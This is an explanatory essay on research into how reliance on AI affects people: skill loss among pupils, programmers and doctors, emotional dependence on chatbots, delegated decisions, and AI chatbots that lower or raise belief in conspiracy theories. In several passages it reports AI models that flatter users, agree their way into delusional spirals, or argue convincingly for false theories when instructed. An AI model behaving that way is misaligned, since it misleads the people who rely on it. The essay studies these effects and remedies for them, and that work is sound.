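Failure to learn a skill is easier to study than loss of one, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to work with or without AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Some pupils practised mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a tutoring version that gave hints designed with teachers, and some without AI. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used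 the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, even though their practice scores had been higher. The tutor largely avoided this harm.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 working programmers who had at least a year of Python experience but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

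The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 17%, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI did not make participants significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer needs to correct an AI's code, probably because participants without AI had more errors to fix (a median of three, compared with one for those with AI).

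Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
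| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The people who left the checking to the AI learned least and took longest. But these groups are very small and participants chose their own way of working, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. The experiment also lasted about an hour, and participants had no job that required them to know Trio. In real work, they might have gone back to learn what they had missed. Agents that write and run code by themselves require even less of a programmer than the chat assistant did, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to harm learning more.

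The pilot studies hint that it is hard to keep people from using AI. In the first, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and in the next, about 25% did so despite a stricter warning. They may have been dependent on AI, or may just have wanted to finish a paid task quickly.

AI's effect on learning is harder to determine outside experiments. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes using an existing skill from forming a new one, and argues that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding skills at scale. It reports that students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams without it. But exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so the gap may have little to do with AI.

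### Losing a skill already held

To measure skill loss, researchers need people who are already skilled and a record of how well those people perform without AI. Colonoscopy provides both. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for polyps, some of which (adenomas) can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the same video and mark anything that resembles a polyp.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. It compared only examinations that the doctors performed without AI. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct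 evidence that doctors lose skill after exposure to AI.

The study was not randomized and compared three months on each side of the change, so the drop may reflect seasonal differences, other changes at the clinics, or a different mix of patients. Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after statistical adjustment (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), but adjustment accounts only for differences the researchers recorded. If doctors used the software more for patients likely to have adenomas, for example, they would have found fewer in the remaining patients even if their skill had not declined.

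Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have changed a habit without losing an ability. A doctor who is used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less actively when the software is off. One study found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance with the software on. This habit could fade soon after the software is removed, whereas a doctor who could no longer recognise a flat polyp would need retraining.

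*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that thirteen doctors performed at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI software, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
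|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps while they had the software. Neither group's results differed significantly between the phases before and after it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary, because the doctors there were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance.

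This is plausible, but the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for the phase after using the software, compared with the phase before, was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, so the extra practice could have hidden some harm from the AI. Three of these seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

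Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline in the three years after AI arrived, although ordinary learning could have hidden a loss there too. A stronger test would randomly give the software to half of a large group of experienced doctors for a year and measure everyone's unaided detection during and after that year. For now, there is better evidence that AI can keep beginners from learning than that it makes experts lose their skills.

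### Emotional dependence

A person who could still correct an AI may not want to if she has become attached to it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial at MIT and OpenAI on what affects emotional dependence. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice). They measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, which covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

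The random assignment shows most directly that a chatbot's format affects how much people use it. Participants used the text version for 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.56 and the engaging voice for 6.16. For a given amount of use, the voices were associated with slightly less dependence than text (regression coefficients of −0.07 and −0.11). Personal topics were associated with slightly less dependence than a free choice of topic (−0.06), but with slightly more loneliness (0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4).

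These comparisons hold daily use constant, even though the format itself had changed daily use. If an engaging voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them dependent, the adjustment hides that part of the harm. It can also make the groups less comparable, because someone who talks to a text chatbot for ten minutes a day may be a different kind of person from someone who talks for the same time to a chatbot with an engaging voice.

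The more alarming results are correlations. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than others who had started at similar levels. The advantages of voice also faded with heavy use. But Fang and colleagues did not assign people to heavy use. Participants may have turned to the chatbot more because their month was going badly or because they were becoming attached to it. Dependence could be both a cause and a result of heavy use, as in a feedback loop, but this trial cannot separate the two directions.

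The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season might explain why loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the nine groups. Most participants were also far from dependent. After a week of use, the average dependence score was 1.45 out of 5.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a trial that varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. In it, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of the open model Llama 3.1 for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship. They added or subtracted different amounts of it to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for closeness, and randomly assigned participants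 to them. A separate test with 297 people confirmed that the versions formed an even scale and that the changes did not make the model less coherent.

The effects depended on both the dose and the length of exposure. The study assigned the warmer chatbots at random, so lonelier people could not choose them, as they can choose to spend more time with ChatGPT. It therefore provides much better evidence about the effects of a chatbot's manner than a correlation with heavy use does. Still, four weeks of short, scheduled conversations may differ a good deal from years with a chosen companion.

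### Users who hand over decisions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost control in ordinary AI use. The four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, had AI models rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The models looked for conversations that might distort a user's view of reality, and for ones in which users left moral judgements to Claude or let it make personal decisions and write personal messages for them. Severe delegation of each kind appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

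About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In a typical severe case, a user asked what to write to a romantic partner. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis, and advised waiting three or four hours before sending. The user sent the message and came back for help with the next one.

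Some users later told Claude that they regretted a message or that it had not sounded like them. The researchers found signs of such regretted actions in 0.018% of all conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because the method detects regret only when a user returns to the same conversation and says so.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for these problems, but less often than average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values. The corrective feedback seems to come late. A user may like a well-written message at once but not learn for days that sending it damaged a relationship. A company that trains its models on early ratings would reward the message before she came to regret it.

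In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share with at least a moderate potential for these problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025 but stayed below 10%. It increased sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the new Claude models released at about that time. People may have become more willing to tell a chatbot about their troubles. Users may also have rated fewer ordinary failures as the models improved, leaving a larger share of ratings about personal matters.

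The study examined each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether anyone's ability to decide declined over time. But it describes people who might be in such a loop. Some asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and some were distressed when they reached the message limit. About a quarter of users with moderate or severe dependence seemed to have no working support from other people, and so nobody close to them who might notice if they had stopped deciding for themselves.

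### When losing a skill is safe

People have handed many skills to tools without harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They do not count this as a loss of power, because she still gets where she wants to go. She would gain little from practising with a sextant, since GPS is more accurate and works under cloud.

Relying on a better tool can be sensible even for someone who can no longer check it. Suppose a person makes errors in 10% of her tasks, while a tool makes them in 2% and she catches four-fifths of those, leaving 0.4% of the results wrong. If she loses the skill to check, that figure rises to 2%. This is five times as many undetected errors, but still far fewer than she would make without the tool. She also saves the time she would have spent on practice.

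This argument holds only if the tool's error rate stays near 2% and someone can tell when it doesn't. Suppose an update raises it to 15%. She would now do better alone, at least until her own skill faded, but she has no way to find out. With GPS, she can notice a fault without a sextant, because she checks the tool with a different skill from the one she lost. If the screen places her boat in the middle of a field, or the lighthouse on the wrong side, she can see that something is wrong.

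A person who loses a skill also loses the ability to check the tool if the check depends on that skill and nothing else exposes the error in time. In colonoscopy, if the software marks harmless tissue and the doctor removes it, a laboratory can discover the mistake. But if the software and the doctor both miss a polyp, the laboratory has no sample to test, and the first sign may be a cancer years later. The doctor's unaided ability to spot polyps is the main protection against a miss, so a decline in that ability matters even in a clinic where the software is always on.

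The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment face a similar division. Some faults are obvious because the program crashes, and automated tests can catch many others. But someone who never learned how Trio works may not recognise a fault that appears only when thousands of people use the program at once. For personal decisions, Sharma and colleagues draw the line at the skills a person needs to see her situation accurately, judge it by her own values and act on that judgement. No tool can judge better than she can whether an apology says what she means, so a chatbot cannot make that judgement for her if she stops making it herself.

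A bookkeeper who relies on an AI can safely forget how to add up a column, because an arithmetic error will stop the accounts from balancing. But the accounts will still balance if the AI records a private holiday as a business expense. If she can no longer recognise that mistake, she may not learn of it until the tax office finds it.

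## What keeps a closely coupled pair correcting its errors

A short conversation with a chatbot can also weaken a false belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence for it and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo received these answers and an instruction to argue against the theory. The conversations lasted three rounds and averaged 8.4 minutes. A control group talked to the same model about an unrelated topic.

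In the first experiment, participants' confidence in their theory fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. After the first experiment, 27.4% of treated participants were less than 50% confident in their theory, compared with 2.4% of controls. The researchers questioned participants again ten days and two months later and found no significant change. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview.

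These figures come from an analysis that contained mistakes. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, published in *Science* in 2026, reports that the analysis had not applied the screening criteria as the paper described them, and that a coding error had added surplus rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,044 people with complete belief ratings. They still report a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

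Later experiments tested which part of the conversation changes people's beliefs. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 participants. Their beliefs weakened even when they knew the chatbot was meant to change their minds, and when it offered information without trying to persuade them. The effect disappeared only when the chatbot had to persuade them without any counterevidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the method to beliefs tied to a centuries-old prejudice.

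The effect is weaker when there is little evidence to cite. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 people who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking with a chatbot within days of the event lowered their confidence in those beliefs by about 7 points. That was still five to seven times the effect of a fact sheet with 15 referenced items, perhaps because a fact sheet cannot respond to a reader's own reasons. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports a follow-up to the Trump experiment after a second attempt on his life two months later. Participants who had discussed their theory with the chatbot were half as likely as those in the comparison groups to believe conspiracy theories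 about the new event. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive.

### The same conversation in both directions

None of this means that conversation with an AI favours the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

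| Model and instructions | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Change when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

The coupling was about equally close in both directions, and the researchers' instructions determined whether the feedback corrected errors or amplified them. People who trusted AI more moved further towards whichever side the chatbot took. In control terms, trust raises the gain on the AI's message, which helps if the message is a correction and harms if it is not.

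In the successful conversations, the chatbot had a fixed aim that the user could not change by insisting, and it drew on evidence the user had not supplied. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations of delusional spirals, by contrast, the chatbot picks whatever supports the user's latest statement. The successful chatbot also disagreed openly from its first reply, so participants knew they had an opposing view to weigh. Many still rejected what they read.

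A misled person can recover in the same way. After the standard GPT-4o had argued for a theory, a second conversation that rebutted its false claims lowered belief by 15.4 points, to slightly below where it had started. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10. But the researchers also told these participants that the first chatbot had deceived them, which nobody tells a user whose chatbot has been flattering her for months.

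All of these conversations were short, and the participants were ordinary survey respondents, so the results may not carry over to someone experiencing a delusion. People also have to be willing to talk to such a chatbot, which the researchers who ran the experiments on recent events see as a challenge, New Atlas reports.

### Steering with the machine

A steering wheel can let a driver feel when the automation would steer differently. In *Sharing Control Between Humans and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, Griffiths and Gillespie (2005) fitted the steering wheel of a driving simulator with a motor that steered to keep the car in its lane. Drivers could feel what it was doing and either go along with it or overpower it. In three experiments with 11 participants, the assistance improved lane-keeping by at least 30%. It also reduced the drivers' need to look at the road by 29%, or let them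 react 18 milliseconds sooner to a second task.

The Falcon captain could feel his autopilot too, but he mistook its resistance for a heavy control column and pulled harder until the autopilot disengaged. A force helps only if the person knows what it means and can oppose it without the machine suddenly disengaging. The simulator drivers could also see the lane, a standard that neither they nor the motor could alter. Shared steering does make it harder to swerve around something the automation has not detected, because the driver has to push against the motor.

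### When a pair does better than either partner alone

The power to override an AI improves decisions only if the person uses it in the right cases. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They express differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

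People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23). The pair beat both partners when the person was the better one (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Two tasks illustrate the difference, both from one set of experiments with the same interface and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
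|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, so they usually had to judge when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at making this judgement. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which answer is right when the AI disagrees with her. The evidence on lost skill fits this explanation, because a person who can no longer do the task alone has moved from the first row of the table towards the second.

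The analysis found no significant benefit from showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence level. Pairs lost accuracy when choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27), while the effect for writing and other creative work was positive but not significant (g = 0.19). Only three of the experiments divided a task in advance so that each partner did the part it was better at, and their average effect was also positive but not significant.

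Most of these experiments predate today's chatbots, but the Pakistani trial that compared doctors with and without a language model fits the pattern. The doctors improved with the model but still did worse than the model alone. As models improve, more tasks will probably be like this. A human check may then lower average accuracy, and the case for keeping it will have to depend on the person catching the AI's rare, serious errors. Average accuracy on single decisions is also weak evidence of whether errors grow over many rounds, because a pair can be a few points less accurate on each decision without its errors growing.

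### Protecting the person's own judgement

One way to preserve an independent view is to have the person answer before seeing the AI's advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in X-ray images. Those who recorded a provisional answer first took no longer, but they were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the advice less useful and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it rather than better at judging the advice.

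Answering before seeing the AI's answer also does not protect a person's own standard of judgment over a long period. Participants in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment always answered first, and their answers still drifted towards the classifier's bias. Exposure to an accurate algorithm, however, improved people's estimates.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people make decisions with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would have rejected the most effective ones.

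### Keeping a reviewer alert

People stop looking for what they rarely find, and planted errors are meant to counter this. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in crowded images. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airport scanners already insert pictures of weapons into images of real luggage, partly to keep staff alert. According to HBS AI Institute, Michael Lingzhi Li plans to test whether a small number of deliberate errors would also keep people alert when they check an AI over long periods. He calls this "controlled error injection", and there are no results yet.

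Suppose a reviewer checks 200 AI answers a day, of which one is wrong, and catches half of such errors. If planting nine more errors among the answers raises her catch rate to 80%, she misses one real error every five days instead of every two. But she has nine extra errors to deal with each day, and she may also raise more false alarms, because someone who expects errors is more likely to see them in correct answers. The system must also reliably remove the planted errors she misses, which would be almost two a day even at an 80% catch rate.

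Even if planted errors don't keep people alert, they would provide a separate measure of a person's feedback control. If the person began catching a smaller share of them, an employer could notice months before a real error did damage.

Showing accuracy ratings beside the advice is an easier way to help people judge it, and it raised doctors' scores in the trial with ChatGPT-5.1. The ratings help only if they are reliable and come from a source other than the advice itself.

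### Bringing in evidence from outside

A second source is useful to the extent that it misses different errors from the first. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, together they miss 1%. If the second catches only half of what the first misses, together they miss 5%. A second chatbot trained on similar data and given the same user's account of events may miss many of the same errors as the first. It can still help if its task is different. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, another copy of GPT-4o, instructed to rebut the standard GPT-4o's false claims, corrected them.

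Other people can serve as a check even before they respond. In the last of these experiments, participants also drafted a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when it argued for the theories, but the share of participants ready to post in favour of one rose by only 8.8 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant. Arguing against the theories lowered that share by 23.9 percentage points across all the models. People may be more careful with claims that others will see than with those they make in a private chatbot conversation.

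Starting a fresh conversation removes the chatbot's own earlier messages, which were the strongest influence on its later ones in *The Dynamics of Delusion*. The evidence that this helps is indirect, because nobody in that study was assigned to start afresh. The user also still holds her belief, and the chatbot may carry it over through its memory. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 adopted the user's mistake far more often when it had only a memory system's notes than when it had the whole earlier conversation. Starting a new conversation with memory on may therefore be worse than continuing the old one. A user who wants an independent second opinion would have to switch off the memory and ask the question without saying which answer she favours. This would be less convenient and would remove some context that a good answer may need.

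Pauses work similarly if new information arrives during them. The bakery owner who waits until Saturday gets new sales figures. If she waits a day and learns nothing new, her belief may be as strong as before, though she will have had fewer rounds of reinforcement.

### Making the AI less agreeable

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and left its ability to argue against them about the same. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. But even the conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 5 points, because true facts can mislead if someone selects them for that purpose, as the models of factual sycophants predicted.

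OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-5* (August 2025) that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. The company conceded that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction.

Independent tests of later models have had mixed results. GPT-5.1 did not become significantly more agreeable when Jain and colleagues gave it a user's history or profile. But in Batista and Griffiths' experiment, people trying to discover a number rule succeeded far less often when they worked with an unmodified GPT-5.1 than when they saw random examples of the rule. GPT-5.2 gave in often when it had memory notes. Yet when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues instructed it to promote conspiracy theories, it mostly refused or argued against them, and belief in them fell by 14 points. That experiment tested whether the model would obey an instruction to mislead, not whether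 it flatters a user who already believes something.

None of these studies repeated OpenAI's own test, so they neither confirm nor refute its percentages. But they show that a low rate on one set of prompts doesn't reliably predict how a model behaves when it has notes on the user or chooses which examples to show. A useful test would also count how often the model contradicts users who are right, because a developer can lower any rate of agreement by making a model disagree indiscriminately. That would ruin its usefulness for correcting errors.

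### Limiting what happens automatically

A limit on automatic action contains the consequences of a conversation without changing the conversation itself. Suppose the bakery's ordering software cannot change the number of loaves by more than 10% a week. If the owner talks herself into raising her estimate from 200 loaves to 344 in one evening, she bakes 220 that Saturday and has 20 left unsold. The limit reduces the gain between what she believes and how much she bakes, much as the 260-knot limit did for the Falcon. But if demand really doubles, she needs eight weeks to catch up.

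Experiments on levels of automation found a similar trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failures. An approval button protects less than it seems to if the reviewer has too much to read, as the software company's silent approvals suggest. A cap on the size of a change, or a delay that lets the owner cancel an order, works even when nobody is paying attention.

### Bounding how often an AI misleads a correct user

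An AI can also adjust its own influence when it finds that it has misled people. *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for doing this over a conversation of any length. In each round, the person names a set of answers she considers possible, and the AI replies with its own set. The two can discuss the problem freely between rounds. After the conversation ends, they learn the true answer.

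The method counts two kinds of error. Counterfactual harm occurs if, in any round, the person's set contains the true answer and the AI's set leaves it out. A failure of complementarity occurs if the true answer is missing from both the person's final set and the AI's. The user decides in advance how often each may happen.

To build its set, the AI gives every possible answer a probability p. It keeps one of the person's candidates if 1 − p is no greater than a threshold τ, and adds an answer she has not named if 1 − p is no greater than a second threshold, λ. With τ at 0.9, it drops one of her candidates only if it considers that answer less than 10% likely. After each problem, τ changes by the rule

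τ(t+1) = max(0, τ(t) + η · (E(t) − ε))

where E is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it did not, ε is the permitted rate of harm and η is the step size. With ε at 5% and η at 0.1, each harmful reply raises τ by 0.095, which makes the AI slower to discard the person's candidates. Each problem without harm lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless problems thus cancel one harmful one. The threshold λ follows the same rule for failures of complementarity.

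This is negative feedback in the ordinary sense, with η as the gain. Over T problems, the average rate of harm cannot exceed

ε + (1 + η)/(η · T)

however the person behaves and whatever problems arrive. With the numbers above, the limit is about 6% after 1,000 problems but 60% after 20, so it offers little protection at the start.

Noorani and colleagues tested the method with 50 people who each did 20 problems. A participant saw a cluttered image for one second and guessed how many triangles, for example, it contained, giving a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI that had a noisy version of the image replied with its own set of numbers. The participant then saw the image again for half a second, revised the guess, received another reply and gave a final answer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three settings of the method.

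| Setting | Permitted rate of harm | Permitted rate of failure to supply a missing answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

The error rates settled near their targets, although new people kept arriving with different abilities and habits. The AI's errors affected participants' answers. In setting A, people who started with the right answer abandoned it 35.3% of the time when the AI's set left it out, compared with 5.1% when the set included it. In setting B, people who started with a wrong answer found the right one 35.8% of the time when the AI's set contained it, compared with 6.4% when it did not. Harder images may explain some of these gaps, since they could mislead both the AI and the person. The randomized comparison between settings is better evidence, and it showed the same pattern: people abandoned correct answers more often in B than in A, and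 recovered from wrong ones more often in A than in C.

The guarantee limits the share of all problems, not just those on which the person was right, in which the AI leaves out a right answer she had. If she starts with the right answer in a fifth of her problems and never finds it in the rest, a 5% limit allows the AI to leave it out in a quarter of the cases where she had it. The guarantee also does not limit the length of the AI's list, so an AI could meet it by listing every possible number. Every participant used one of the three settings, so the experiment does not show whether the method works better than an ordinary AI assistant or no assistant.

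Above all, the pair has to learn the true answer after each problem. The bakery owner can get it from the till every Saturday. Nobody can provide it to a user who believes she has a cosmic mission, and the answer to a question such as whether to open a second shop may come years too late to adjust anything.

### What users and companies want

A company that adopts an effective remedy may lose customers. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the agreeable chatbot and were more willing to return to it. In the first two experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants also rated the arguments of a chatbot without safeguards higher when it argued for their theory (an average of 4.11 out of 5) than when it argued against it (3.84). They found the chatbot more collaborative and informative when it argued for the theory, too. A later analysis in the same paper,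 which pools all four experiments, reports the opposite preference, and the paper does not explain the conflict.

Correction did not reduce people's trust in AI in these experiments. Trust rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale after the chatbot without safeguards had argued against a theory, and by 0.52 points after it had argued for one. Honest disagreement may therefore carry a modest commercial penalty, at least among people who were initially unsure. People who look to a chatbot for comfort could react quite differently.

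OpenAI faced this conflict in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users had liked the new version in small trials, and the company relied on the favourable numbers when it released the update, even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

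A developer could ask for a second rating a week or a month after the advice, when users know how it turned out. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave lower ratings when they had acted on advice and regretted it, which suggests that late ratings would carry different information. These ratings would give the developer a better training signal, but they would be fewer, harder to connect to a particular reply and slower to collect, so the developer would wait longer for feedback to train on.

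### The case against friction

Friction, meaning anything that makes advice harder to accept, can also keep a person from using good advice. The radiologists who answered first resisted the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. The Pakistani doctors who did worse than their own language model would have gained from deferring to it more often. If a ward adds a warning to every recommendation, staff may learn to ignore the warnings, as they do on the ward where alarms sound all night.

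Suppose a person accepts 90% of an AI's good advice and 50% of its bad advice, and an extra step, such as a confirmation screen, reduces those rates to 80% and 30%. If following bad advice does as much harm as following good advice does good, the step is worth having only when more than a third of the advice is bad. If bad advice does ten times as much harm, the break-even point falls to about 5%. The screen could therefore be worth having when a bookkeeper transfers money abroad but not when she sorts receipts.

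This favours matching friction to the stakes and to how hard a mistake is to reverse, and choosing steps that add information over steps that only add effort. A second click gives the bakery owner nothing to compare with her plan. Reading last Saturday's sales beside the order button would take her no longer than clicking again, and it might stop her from baking 344 loaves.
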